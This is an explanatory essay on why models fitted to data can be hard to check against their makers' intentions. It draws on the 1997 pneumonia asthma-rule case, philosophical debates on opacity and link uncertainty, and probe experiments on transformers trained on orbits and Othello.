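# Interpretability limits of data-driven models: why we may be unable to check a learned system's decisions against our intentions

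## Models fitted to data, and the argument that we cannot check them

Interpretability is the degree to which people can obtain faithful explanations of a machine-learning model, meaning explanations that match what the model computes. The word also refers to research that tries to increase it. This research is needed because a computer procedure builds the model by adjusting a set of numbers until the outputs agree with recorded data, without anyone writing down the rules the model follows. The model can predict well even when its makers can't say why its predictions are right, which makes it hard for them to establish that it will keep doing what they want. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is.

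### The pneumonia study

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. With such predictions, a hospital could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which costs less and is safer for people who are only mildly ill. The researchers fitted the models to the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on another 4,352. About 11% of the 14,199 patients had died. Each record listed 46 findings from the start of the hospital stay, including age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. One of the eight methods produced rules that a person could read, such as one predicting survival for anyone under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a set level.

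*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule, learned from a dataset of pneumonia patients, that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

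The 1997 paper does not report the asthma rule, so the story depends on this later account, whose lead author had worked on the original project. The story is still well supported, because when Caruana and colleagues fitted a new model to the same 14,199 patients, it also predicted a lower risk for those with asthma.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, but the researchers decided against using them on patients and chose logistic regression instead, an older statistical method that adds up weighted terms for the findings. How much accuracy they gave up depends on the dataset. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who lived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On the 14,199 patients, the network beat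 logistic regression by only about 0.02. Caruana and colleagues also quote a much wider gap, 0.86 against 0.77, from a second, smaller dataset.

*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) describes that dataset, which covered 2,287 patients. The models had to predict severe complications and some emergencies as well as death. Even there, the network's lead over logistic regression is weaker evidence for networks than it seems. Logistic regression scored 0.829 when the researchers fitted it to 800 patients but only 0.774 when they fitted it to 1,601, possibly because of how they selected its variables. The readable rules scored 0.851 against the network's 0.863, a difference that was not statistically significant.

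The team rejected the network because nobody knew what other patterns like the asthma one it contained. They assumed it had learned the asthma pattern, since the rule learner had, and they knew several ways to repair that, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients. Caruana and colleagues give a hypothetical example of another such pattern: if pregnant women with pneumonia also get aggressive treatment, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend against admitting them. In logistic regression, a person could find the weight on asthma and change its sign, but the network had no comparable weight to inspect.

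The 2015 model showed that the worry had some basis. It was a readable kind of model that adds up one curve per finding and a few terms for pairs of findings. It scored 0.857 on the large dataset, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Its curves showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the original study had not recognised either pattern as a problem. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too got earlier or more aggressive care, but they did not establish this.

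### What a learned model is

A *learned model* is a function whose parameters (its adjustable numbers) come from data rather than from a theory. The 1997 network took in 63 numbers per patient (the 46 findings, 17 of them in two versions), passed them through eight intermediate units and output one number between 0 and 1, the estimated chance of death. It had about 600 parameters, usually called weights.

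Write θ for all the weights together, xᵢ for the findings of patient i, yᵢ for what happened to that patient (0 for survival, 1 for death) and f(xᵢ; θ) for the network's output. The *loss* is one number for how badly the outputs miss the outcomes. In least-squares fitting, the standard choice for such a network, it is the average squared miss over the N training patients:

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))²

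*Training* means changing θ to make L(θ) smaller. For each weight, the procedure works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Training the pneumonia network took 20,000 passes through the training data and about a day on a workstation of the time. A flexible function can reach a low loss by fitting chance patterns among the patients in the training set, so the researchers judged the network on the 4,352 patients they had kept out of that set, which is called a *held-out test*.

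Clinicians chose the 46 findings, and training then adjusted the weights only to reduce the loss. Nothing in the training procedure refers to lungs, bacteria or antibiotics.

A model derived from theory gets its form from a claim about how the phenomenon works. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) uses the example of Ceres, an asteroid that astronomers lost in the sun's glare in 1801 after 22 observations. Carl Friedrich Gauss predicted where it would reappear by adjusting six numbers in an equation that came from Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Habaraduwa credits Kepler with the explanation and Gauss with only a prediction, but Gauss fitted the data within a form that Kepler's laws had already fixed. His six numbers describe an orbit, so an astronomer could say what each one meant. Nobody could do that for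 the 600 weights of the pneumonia network. A theory can also give reasons to expect things not yet seen, as general relativity did with black holes.

### Breiman's two cultures

The best-known statement of the contrast comes from the statistician Leo Breiman (2001), who in *Statistical Modeling* pictured nature as a box that takes in inputs x and produces outcomes y. Statisticians in the "data modeling culture" assume a form for the inside of the box, such as a linear equation plus random noise, estimate its parameters, and draw conclusions about nature from the estimates. People in the "algorithmic modeling culture" treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts y well on new cases. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data modeling culture and thought this was a serious mistake. He pointed out that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism,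 and may be wrong about nature if the model imitates it badly.

His division differs slightly from the one between learned and theory-derived models. Logistic regression, one of his standard data models, is a learned model that people happen to be able to read. Its weights for pneumonia were fitted to data rather than derived from a theory of the disease.

Breiman also denied that pursuing accuracy meant giving up information. He reanalysed records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables for each. Logistic regression misclassified 17.4% of held-out patients, hardly better than the 20.6% error from predicting that everyone would survive, and its weights singled out variables 7 and 11. A random forest, which takes a vote among many partly randomised decision trees, misclassified 12.3%. To see which variables the forest depended on, Breiman scrambled them one at a time and measured how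 much the error grew. Variables 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest given either one alone had an error of only 14.3%. So the readable model had singled out the wrong variables, and the unreadable one was the better guide to which variables mattered. This is evidence against equating readability with knowledge, but knowing which variables matter does not explain why they do. The same scrambling could have shown that asthma matters to a pneumonia prediction, but a doctor would still not have learned that the reason was intensive care.

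The journal printed replies, and the one by the statistician David Cox bears most directly on the pneumonia case. Cox accepted black-box prediction where the new cases closely resemble the data, and suggested short-term economic forecasting and flood warnings as examples. But predictions often concern quite different conditions, and Cox thought they then become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Using hospital records to decide which patients to send home involves such a change of conditions. Judea Pearl, who works on the mathematics of cause and effect, recalled a similar distinction in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020). In 2001, he had taken Breiman to be separating models that describe data from models of the process that generates it, which are also called causal models.

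### Opacity, explanation, verification and intention

A model is *opaque* when people cannot follow its workings well enough to say why it gives an output. A model can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret. Anyone on the pneumonia project could have printed out all 600 weights, but Cooper and colleagues still wrote in 1997 that it is difficult to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned.

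Interpretability comes in degrees. Logistic regression was highly interpretable. The rule-based models were less interpretable than one might expect, because each contained between 90 and 427 rules, but someone willing to read through them could find the rule about asthma.

An *explanation* can be of a model or of the phenomenon it predicts, and confusing the two causes much misunderstanding. An explanation of the model gives the reason for its output, such as that a patient got a low score partly because the weight on asthma is negative. An explanation of the phenomenon gives the reason the world is that way, such as that asthmatic patients died less often because they went to intensive care. An explanation of the model is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Suppose a network scored a thirty-year-old asthmatic woman as low risk mainly because of the asthma input. If someone attributed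 the score to her age, any doctor would find the explanation plausible, but it would be unfaithful.

*Verification* means establishing that a system has a stated property, and the precise statement of the property is a *specification*. A specification for the pneumonia model might require that, with all other findings x held fixed, a history of asthma never lowers the predicted risk:

f(x, asthma = yes) ≥ f(x, asthma = no), for every x

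If a logistic regression has no interaction terms, we can check that a finding always moves the prediction in the intended direction by looking at the sign of its weight. To check the same thing in a neural network, we have to rule out exceptions among all possible combinations of findings.

The *intention* behind a system is what the people responsible want it to do, including what they never wrote down. The doctors wanted to send home the patients who would do well at home. The 1997 records covered only hospital patients, so the researchers had the models predict death in hospital as a close substitute. The low score for asthmatics correctly reflected their risk of dying under the usual care, but it was dangerous when used as advice about whom to send home.

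### The argument

With these terms the case for doubting that we can check learned models runs as follows.

1. Training selects for predictive accuracy, and a model can be accurate without giving us any account of the phenomenon.
2. Without such an account, we can check the model's decisions only by testing its behaviour or by proving that it has stated properties.
3. Neither testing nor proof shows that the model will act as intended in the situations that matter.
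4. The explanations that people recover from a trained model are not faithful and complete enough to fill the gap.

Therefore we may be unable to check whether the model's decisions match our intentions.

Habaraduwa comes close to this, arguing that a model fitted to data leaves us with one more phenomenon to explain and may fail on cases unlike its data. The essay is mainly about understanding, though, and does not consider what a formal proof could establish. Caruana (2017) drew the practical conclusion in a talk. He imagined a model fitted to the records of a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95 on the test set, and asked whether it was safe to use. He said it was not, unless a human expert could first understand and edit it.

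Premise 1 asserts a possibility that is hard to deny. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that deep networks often predict accurately without the explicit theories that scientists have traditionally favoured. His leading example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has supplied more than 200 million predicted shapes to a public database. But "can be accurate without" is a weak claim. It is compatible with some learned models teaching us about their subject. When a model does not, the obstacle may be a lack of evidence connecting it to the world, which philosophers call link uncertainty, more than the model's complexity.

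The step from premise 1 to premise 2 needs care, because the pneumonia doctors did have an account of the phenomenon. They knew from their own experience of hospitals why asthmatic patients survived, and this allowed them to see that the rule was dangerous. But they had no account of the network. This kind of check seems to require both an account of the model, to find out what it has picked up, and an account of the phenomenon, to judge whether that is acceptable. So premise 2 is more defensible if "such an account" covers an explanation of why the model's outputs come out right, wherever that explanation comes from. Even then, testing and proof may not be the only alternatives. The team inferred the network's asthma fault from a different model fitted for the same purpose, which is neither a test of the network nor a proof about it. Once they suspected asthma, they could easily have tested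 for it by switching the asthma input on and off and watching the score, but it was hard to know what to suspect.

The study clearly illustrates premise 3 for testing. The held-out patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same kind of care, so relying on the asthma pattern would have improved a model's score. Cooper and colleagues stated in 1997 that their use of the data required them to assume that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They noted that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would provide the ideal data but would be unethical. The second dataset included people treated at home, which reduced the problem without removing it. Of the 394 test patients whom the network would have sent home, 132 had been in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in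 2005 that they did not know how those patients would have fared at home. Proof has a different weakness, because someone would have had to think of asthma before trying to prove the asthma property of the network.

Premise 4 is false for some models. Anyone could read an explanation off the logistic regression, and that explanation was faithful and, for the purpose, complete. But Caruana and colleagues warn that their own readable model explains its predictions accurately while showing only correlations, so the reader has to supply the causes. For large networks, the premise is a claim about researchers' current methods, and only experiments can settle it.

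This is one of the possibilities that the word "may" leaves open. Better methods could make premise 4 false for networks too, perhaps for small ones first, and for many problems a readable model may work as well as an opaque one. The conclusion also concerns only what a model's makers can know, so the model could still be perfectly good. The pneumonia network's handling of asthma may have been its only serious fault, but no one could tell. Uses also differ in how much assurance they require. Bradley Efron, another statistician who replied to Breiman, remarked that the post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly. An explanation would probably add little there. A hospital has more at stake, but even without fully understanding the network, it could use it as a second opinion, leave the decision to a doctor, and track what happens to the patients with low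 scores.

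## When a model helps us understand what it models

According to Premise 1, a learned model can be accurate without explaining the phenomenon it models. People sometimes express this by saying that the model teaches us nothing, which could mean any of three things.

A model's failures may mean that it does not track the structure of the phenomenon. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) describes a network that climate scientists trained to imitate a slow physical simulation. The network was accurate on test cases but failed when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 degrees, beyond the temperatures in its training data. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh argues that it failed because it had learned correlations among climate variables rather than convection, the rising of warm air that connects them.

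Or they may mean that the model tracks the structure but nobody can read it. Physicists trained a deep network (one with several layers of units between input and output) to pick out signs of new particles in simulated collisions. They first gave it basic measurements such as momenta. Adding quantities that physicists calculate from these, such as the mass of a particle that had decayed, helped only a little, which suggested that the network had already learned something equivalent. But what it had learned was spread across its weights in a form that no physicist would recognise.

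The phenomenon may also have no short account. The philosopher Paul Humphreys wrote of processes in which many things happen at once and "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Ezequiel López-Rubio and Emanuele Ratti make a related argument about molecular biology. The larger a model grows, the less a human mind can organise its parts into a causal story, so biologists who want the best predictions have to give up full explanations of mechanism. But their argument is about models, and it applies to the biology itself only if no small model could predict as well. Whether a short account exists is partly a mathematical question.

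Better tools for reading networks would help if a model has learned the structure of what it models but in a form we can't read. If the model has missed that structure, the tools would only show its correlations more clearly. Researchers can check for this with planetary orbits, where they already know the right answer. If what is being modeled has no short explanation, even a perfect reading of the model might be too long for anyone to use.

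### Kinds of opacity

Most of the philosophical debate is about illegible models, and it starts from a definition that Humphreys gave in 2009. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the epistemically relevant elements of the process, meaning those that bear on what one can know from it:

P is opaque to X at time t ⇔ X does not know, at t, some epistemically relevant element of P

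So a network can be more opaque to a doctor than to its programmer, and it can become less opaque over time. Humphreys also defined a stronger condition, which Florian Boge and Paul Grünke later built on. A process is *essentially* opaque to people who cannot know all the relevant elements, as opposed to people who don't yet know them. The weaker condition is easy to meet because one unknown element is enough, so whether a process counts as opaque depends largely on which elements are considered relevant.

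Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sorts the things one might know about a program into three kinds.

*Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the program as a whole carries out. Large climate models often lack it. Their programmers join separate models of oceans, ice and clouds, and use local fixes with no basis in theory to make them work together. After enough of these fixes, the program may no longer carry out the algorithm its programmers would describe.

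*Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation through two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their field had not noticed.

*Run transparency* is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could discover such an error by studying the algorithm or the code.

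Having one kind of transparency does not guarantee having another. A person could trace every number through a small trained network and still be unable to say what rule its weights implement. Creel concludes that deep networks lack functional transparency. The pneumonia project also had a problem with run transparency, which for Creel includes knowing how people collected the data. Full knowledge of the network's algorithm would have exposed the asthma rule, but the rule arose from how hospitals had treated the patients in the records.

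Humphreys thought that where opacity is unavoidable, scientists should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel disagrees, because even partial transparency helps people find mistakes, and because some leading accounts of scientific explanation require identifying the parts of a mechanism and how they interact.

### Link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan accepts that deep networks are opaque but denies that opacity is what mainly stops them from helping us understand the world.

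Her argument begins with the economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model, which was not fitted to data. Two kinds of coin on the board represent two groups of residents. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and this repeats until no coin moves. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin stays put when as few as 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. Sullivan calls this a *how-possibly explanation*. It shows that mild individual preferences could produce segregation without institutional racism, but not that any real city became segregated that way. Two decades later, empirical studies gave limited evidence that such preferences do affect where people live.

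Until then, the model had *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to be about. Everyone had known the model's rules from the start, so the improvement came from learning more about cities.

Sullivan next argues that not knowing a model's *implementation*, meaning how it carries out its task, can be harmless. A program can compute 7! (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) by keeping a running product, or by defining it as 7 × 6!, then 6! as 6 × 5!, and so on. A climate scientist whose model uses factorials doesn't need to know which method it uses. Similarly, people can learn from Schelling's board without following each coin. But Sullivan thinks a model can explain very little if people know only which outputs go with which inputs, and nothing about what happens in between.

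She then argues that deep networks stay within the limit. Their makers choose the structure, the data and the training procedure, and they measure how well the trained network does on new cases. They can also use indirect methods such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. Such methods can expose a classifier that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Sullivan thinks this rough knowledge is enough to make understanding possible, provided the link is good.

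Finally, she compares three networks that are about equally opaque.

One model classifies photographs of skin as showing melanoma or harmless moles, reportedly more accurately than dermatologists. Its link uncertainty is low because dermatologists already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer. Sullivan thinks the model can help doctors understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, though only for some patients, since its makers trained it mainly on photographs of white skin.

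Deep Patient, a network built at Mount Sinai in New York, predicts disease from medical records. Its makers trained it on over 700,000 patients and tested its predictions of 78 conditions on 76,214 of those patients. Sullivan reports a 15% gain in accuracy. Joel Dudley, one of the makers, said of such models that "we don't know how they work". The network was unexpectedly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often patients are tested does not distinguish those who will develop it. If they were right, the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, which are a poor guide to what causes a disease. Sullivan places the network's link uncertainty in the middle.

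The remaining network guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures of each person, it had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its makers took this as support for the theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But they acknowledged that the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. The link uncertainty is vast here, and Sullivan concludes that the network does not help us understand where sexual orientation comes from.

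Opacity stays roughly constant across the three cases while understanding varies with the link, so the comparison is good evidence that the link matters. It can't show that opacity is irrelevant, because that would require varying the opacity while keeping the link constant. The pneumonia project came close to doing this. Its readable and unreadable models were built from the same records, so the evidence connecting the data with the disease was the same for all of them, yet only the readable ones led anyone to the asthma pattern. Sullivan could fairly answer that a pattern found this way suggests only a hypothesis about its cause until someone checks it, but no one would have had that hypothesis without a readable model.

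### Whether the link can be separated from the model

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, whose objections Buijsman and Durán discuss, agree that a model needs a good link, but they argue that the rest of Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak notion of understanding. *Explanatory understanding* means knowing why something happens, or coming close to knowing. *Objectual understanding* means being familiar with a subject and grasping connections in it, which may be merely statistical. A doctor who learned from Deep Patient that certain entries in a record tend to precede diabetes would gain some objectual understanding, but she still could not say why those patients become diabetic.

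They also think that Sullivan's comparisons overstate how well we understand networks. Anyone who uses a factorial routine knows what function it computes, and Schelling wrote the rule his coins follow, but nobody knows what function a trained network computes. Deep Patient also doesn't offer a how-possibly explanation, as Schelling's model does by showing a possible cause of segregation. Nobody can identify a possible cause of diabetes by looking at Deep Patient. Sullivan credits it with explaining how a single model can predict many diseases, but that is a fact about prediction rather than about what causes the diseases.

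Their most damaging point is that the link and the opacity are hard to separate, because someone who doesn't know what a network relies on can't tell which link needs evidence. This weakens even the melanoma case, since dermatologists' evidence about moles supports the network only if it uses the same aspects of a mole's appearance. Similarly, what zoologists know about how wolves differ from dogs would not support a classifier that relied on the snow. Saliency maps might show what a network used in a particular image, but Räz and Beisbart doubt that they reveal much about how it behaves in general. Buijsman and Durán also complain that Sullivan does not say how to identify the correlations that the melanoma network uses.

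Michael Tamir and Elay Shech raised different problems. They accept that some details of a model are as irrelevant as the colour of ink on a map, but argue that others matter to the thing modelled, like the way a map connects the stations. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (2022), Sullivan answers that a detail's relevance depends on what one wants to know. A model's programming language has no bearing on a disease, but it may matter a lot to someone who wants to know how the model will run in a hospital. She allows that knowing which features a model relies on can help reduce link uncertainty, and that how much one needs to know depends partly on what is at risk. These concessions bring her closer to Räz and Beisbart than her original argument suggests.

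Tamir and Shech also distinguish two kinds of link uncertainty. One is doubt about whether the data and the model represent the thing one cares about, and the other is doubt about whether there is empirical evidence for the connection. Sullivan largely welcomes this distinction and applies it to the pneumonia network, whose asthma pattern was real but represented the wrong thing for someone planning treatment. The distinction matters in practice because records of another 10,000 patients from the same hospitals would have made the connection more certain without making the network's advice any safer.

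Their most radical suggestion is that learned models help us understand relationships among features in the data, and that we should not also expect causal explanations from them. Sullivan objects that scientists study those relationships to learn about the world. On her view, a model prompts an explanation, which evidence from elsewhere must then support. Both sides accept that the network does not supply the causes by itself, and much of their disagreement is about how much credit it should get for the resulting understanding.

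The strongest reason to resist the comparison with Schelling's coins comes from Boge, who asks what a network has learned as well as how it learns. Not knowing how training adjusted the weights is rather like not knowing how each coin moved, and is probably just as harmless. But what the network has learned from the data may be exactly what scientists want to find out. They can sometimes reduce this second kind of opacity without reducing the first. In another study of simulated collisions, physicists learned what a network depended on without studying its training, by removing the information about chosen quantities from the data and measuring how far the network's performance fell. But they could do this only for quantities they had thought of removing. A network that explores data without human labels might detect something for which physicists have no concept yet, and then they would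 not know what to remove.

### Toy models and phenomenological models

Sullivan has since developed the comparison with Schelling into a general account. *Toy models* are very simple models that make drastic *idealizations*, or false assumptions about what they describe, and still refer to something real. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan concedes that deep networks are not simple but argues that they work in a similar way. For example, the simplest kind of network treats its inputs as causally independent even when one influences another, as symptoms can. The melanoma network uses images resized to 299 by 299 pixels, which differ from what people see when they look at a mole.

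Sullivan argues, following the philosopher James Nguyen, that a model very unlike the world can still represent it if people have a key for translating facts about the model into truths about what it models. A photograph with inverted colours supports the same conclusions about a person's face as an ordinary one, as long as the viewer knows to invert them back. For a network, the key has two parts. Some method has to turn the weights into features that people understand, and then someone has to connect those features with the phenomenon.

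Sullivan admits that people may not have the key, and that opacity may begin to matter at this point. This is a large concession, because people normally lack the key to an unreadable network. She proposes that we ask where a network's idealizations fail, but she leaves an account of failure for later work, and it may be hard to give one. Schelling knew which of his assumptions were false because he had made them on purpose. Sullivan also counts a network's reliance on a dependable proxy as an idealization, and the asthma rule was dependable by that standard as long as hospitals kept treating patients the same way.

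Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that the comparison with toy models leads us to expect too much. Schelling had a mechanism and needed evidence that it operated in real cities. With a learned model it is nearly the reverse, because the data come from the real world and what people lack is the mechanism. Jensen therefore compares learned models with *phenomenological models*, which describe a regularity without explaining it. A standard example is Rydberg's formula for the wavelengths λ of light that hydrogen gives off:

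1/λ = R (1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

Here n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers, with n₂ the larger, and R is a constant that physicists obtained from measurements. The formula was accurate, but it went unexplained for more than twenty years, until Niels Bohr's model of the atom explained it in 1913. Nobody doubted that the formula described hydrogen, but they didn't know why it held. Jensen calls this *mechanism uncertainty*, ignorance of the causes behind a dependency that the model has found. *Machine learning and theory-ladenness* (2026) also compares learned models with phenomenological ones, and argues that people build learned models with little regard for the theories of the science they are meant to serve.

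This describes the asthma pattern better than link uncertainty does, since the pattern was real and its mechanism was missing from the model. It fits the orientation network less well, because people could reasonably doubt whether that pattern would hold outside a set of dating profiles, so some of Sullivan's link uncertainty remains. Unlike a network, Rydberg's formula was also only one line long, and any physicist could see which regularity needed explaining.

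### A disease whose cause is unknown

Deep Patient predicted schizophrenia, whose cause is unknown, more accurately than competing models. Suppose a hospital has a similar network and no one has examined how it works. The doctors have learned that ordinary records contain early signs of the illness. Sullivan would call this understanding of a possibility, while Räz and Beisbart would call it a discovery about prediction. On either account, the doctors have learned nothing new about why people become ill.

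Now suppose researchers find that the network relies heavily on entries about poor sleep. To use invented figures, 4% of patients with such an entry later develop schizophrenia, compared with 1% of the others. This finding at least partly answers Boge's question about what the network has learned. For Tamir and Shech, a learned model can help us understand this sort of relationship. Jensen would say that the doctors have a regularity without a mechanism, which seems the most accurate description at this stage.

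At least three mechanisms could explain it. Poor sleep might help to bring on the illness. The illness might disturb sleep long before anyone diagnoses it. Or doctors who already suspect a psychiatric problem might ask more about sleep and record the answers, much as Deep Patient may have tracked doctors' decisions to test for diabetes. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that this is normal when people fit flexible models to observational data with many variables. Many incompatible mechanisms produce essentially the same relationships within the range of the data, so accurate prediction alone doesn't show that anyone has found the right one. All three sleep mechanisms can produce the 4% and 1% figures, and the network would fit them equally well.

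These explanations differ over what would happen if doctors treated the poor sleep. If poor sleep were the whole reason for the difference in risk, successful treatment would lower the risk from 4% to 1%. If the illness were disturbing sleep, or the entry only reflected a doctor's suspicion, the risk would stay at 4%. A clinical trial could show which happens, and Sullivan thinks trials are one way researchers can reduce link uncertainty. If the risk fell, she could say that the network now helps explain why some patients are in danger. But the researchers had to learn that the network was using sleep before they could design the trial, which supports Räz and Beisbart's view that opacity matters too. The toy-model account would have been little help before the trial, because nobody can sort a network's simplifications into harmless and misleading ones without some idea of the cause.

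The trial might also show that sleep explains very little, and that the network's accuracy comes from thousands of weak signs that matter only in combination. In that case, there might be no short explanation of the illness, or there might be one that the network missed. The doctors could not tell which from the network's accuracy.

This makes checking harder than it was in the pneumonia project, where the doctors already knew the reason behind the asthma rule. Doctors have no comparable knowledge of schizophrenia, so even a complete and faithful list of what the network relies on would leave them unsure which items they could safely act on.

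## What trained models have revealed about physics, chess and biology

A model can be accurate without giving anyone an account of the phenomenon, but only experiments can tell us how often this happens. The most informative ones use phenomena that people already understand, because researchers then know what the model should have found. Planetary orbits are a good example. Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described them as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that covers much more than planets. The force F between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, a distance r apart, is

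F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict orbits and then tested whether it had got as far as Newton.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets, and wrote each as a sequence of positions. They divided each axis of the map into 7,000 bins, so that every coordinate became one of 7,000 symbols, or *tokens*. They trained a *transformer*, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next token. It had 109 million parameters, and the training data contained 20 billion tokens.

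The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in the training data. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When the network predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet had stayed where it was.

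Next, they *fine-tuned* the network, which means they briefly trained it further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and the forces it predicted at the remaining points were poor.

To find the rule behind the forces, the researchers used *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits given inputs and outputs. They fine-tuned the transformer on the sizes of the forces in 9,000 simulated systems, took its predictions for 1,000 others, and searched for a formula in m₁, m₂ and r. Searches on five random samples of these predictions produced five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. In one, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), the force doesn't depend on a planet's distance from its sun. The search itself was sound, because it recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions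 of a very simple method that had access to the true masses and positions.

The five formulas are good evidence that the network's forces followed no simple law, but not that the network contained five laws. All the samples came from one fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression always returns some formula. If the predictions follow no short formula, the formula that the regression returns will depend on which points are in the sample. Vafa and colleagues write only that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample.

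A more serious worry is that the network can't work out a light planet's mass from the positions, because the planet's orbit hardly depends on its mass, and Newton's formula needs that number. The researchers reduced this problem by including the correct force at two points of each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other. The best formula for its forces, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was also wrong, so missing information about mass is probably not the main explanation.

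### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a network might have learned something equivalent to Newton's physics in a form that made forces hard to pick up, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test. It measures a network's *inductive bias*, the kind of function it tends to settle on when the data leave several possible. If a network has learned how planets move, a few examples of some new quantity should lead it to a function of the planets' masses, positions and velocities.

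The test is called an *inductive bias probe*. The name is slightly confusing because the test uses only the network's outputs, whereas a *probe* is usually a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity.

The probe is easiest to follow in one of their simpler examples, where a counter moves along a line of five squares. The counter starts on square 1, and each move is left, right or stay. The *state* is the square it is on. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end on square 2, so they lead to the same state. Before applying the probe, the researchers trained networks to predict the next move in long random sequences.

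1. Give each state a label, 0 or 1, by tossing a coin. Make a small dataset of 100 sequences, each with the label of the state it leads to.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the trained network on this dataset.
3. Repeat with new coin tosses until there are 100 datasets and 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Run all the copies on the same new sequences, and compare their predictions for pairs of sequences.

Write φ(x) for the state that a sequence x leads to, and m(x) for the prediction of a fine-tuned copy. The two scores are averages over all the copies and many pairs x and x′:

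respecting state = Pr[ m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

distinguishing state = 1 − Pr[ m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

Both scores are necessary because a network that ignored its input and always predicted 1 would do perfectly on respecting state and fail completely on distinguishing it. The researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, since two coin tosses agree half the time by chance. On the five squares, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, even though its preferred next move was always legal. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

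Orbits need a continuous version of the test, in which the labels are simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The orbit transformer also did badly on this version. Its copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

The researchers also tested Othello, in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over their opponent's. The state is the whole board. A transformer trained on the move lists of 20 million games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time, but scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure the training had not helped.

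Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were mainly tracking which moves were legal, the only thing their training had rewarded. Different boards can allow the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The fine-tuned copies also confused two boards more often when the same moves were legal on both.

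Even so, the networks had learned a good deal about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned them to predict which colour had more discs, the transformer trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without that training. The low probe scores mean that the network did not use the board by default when it had only 100 examples to learn from.

The probe can also test only for a state that someone has already proposed, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. And it measures how a network adapts to new tasks, which may differ from what the network computes on its original task. The orbit transformer could in principle have calculated something like a force while predicting positions, even if fine-tuning failed to draw on it. Settling that required looking inside the network.

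### Newton's force or Kepler's ellipse

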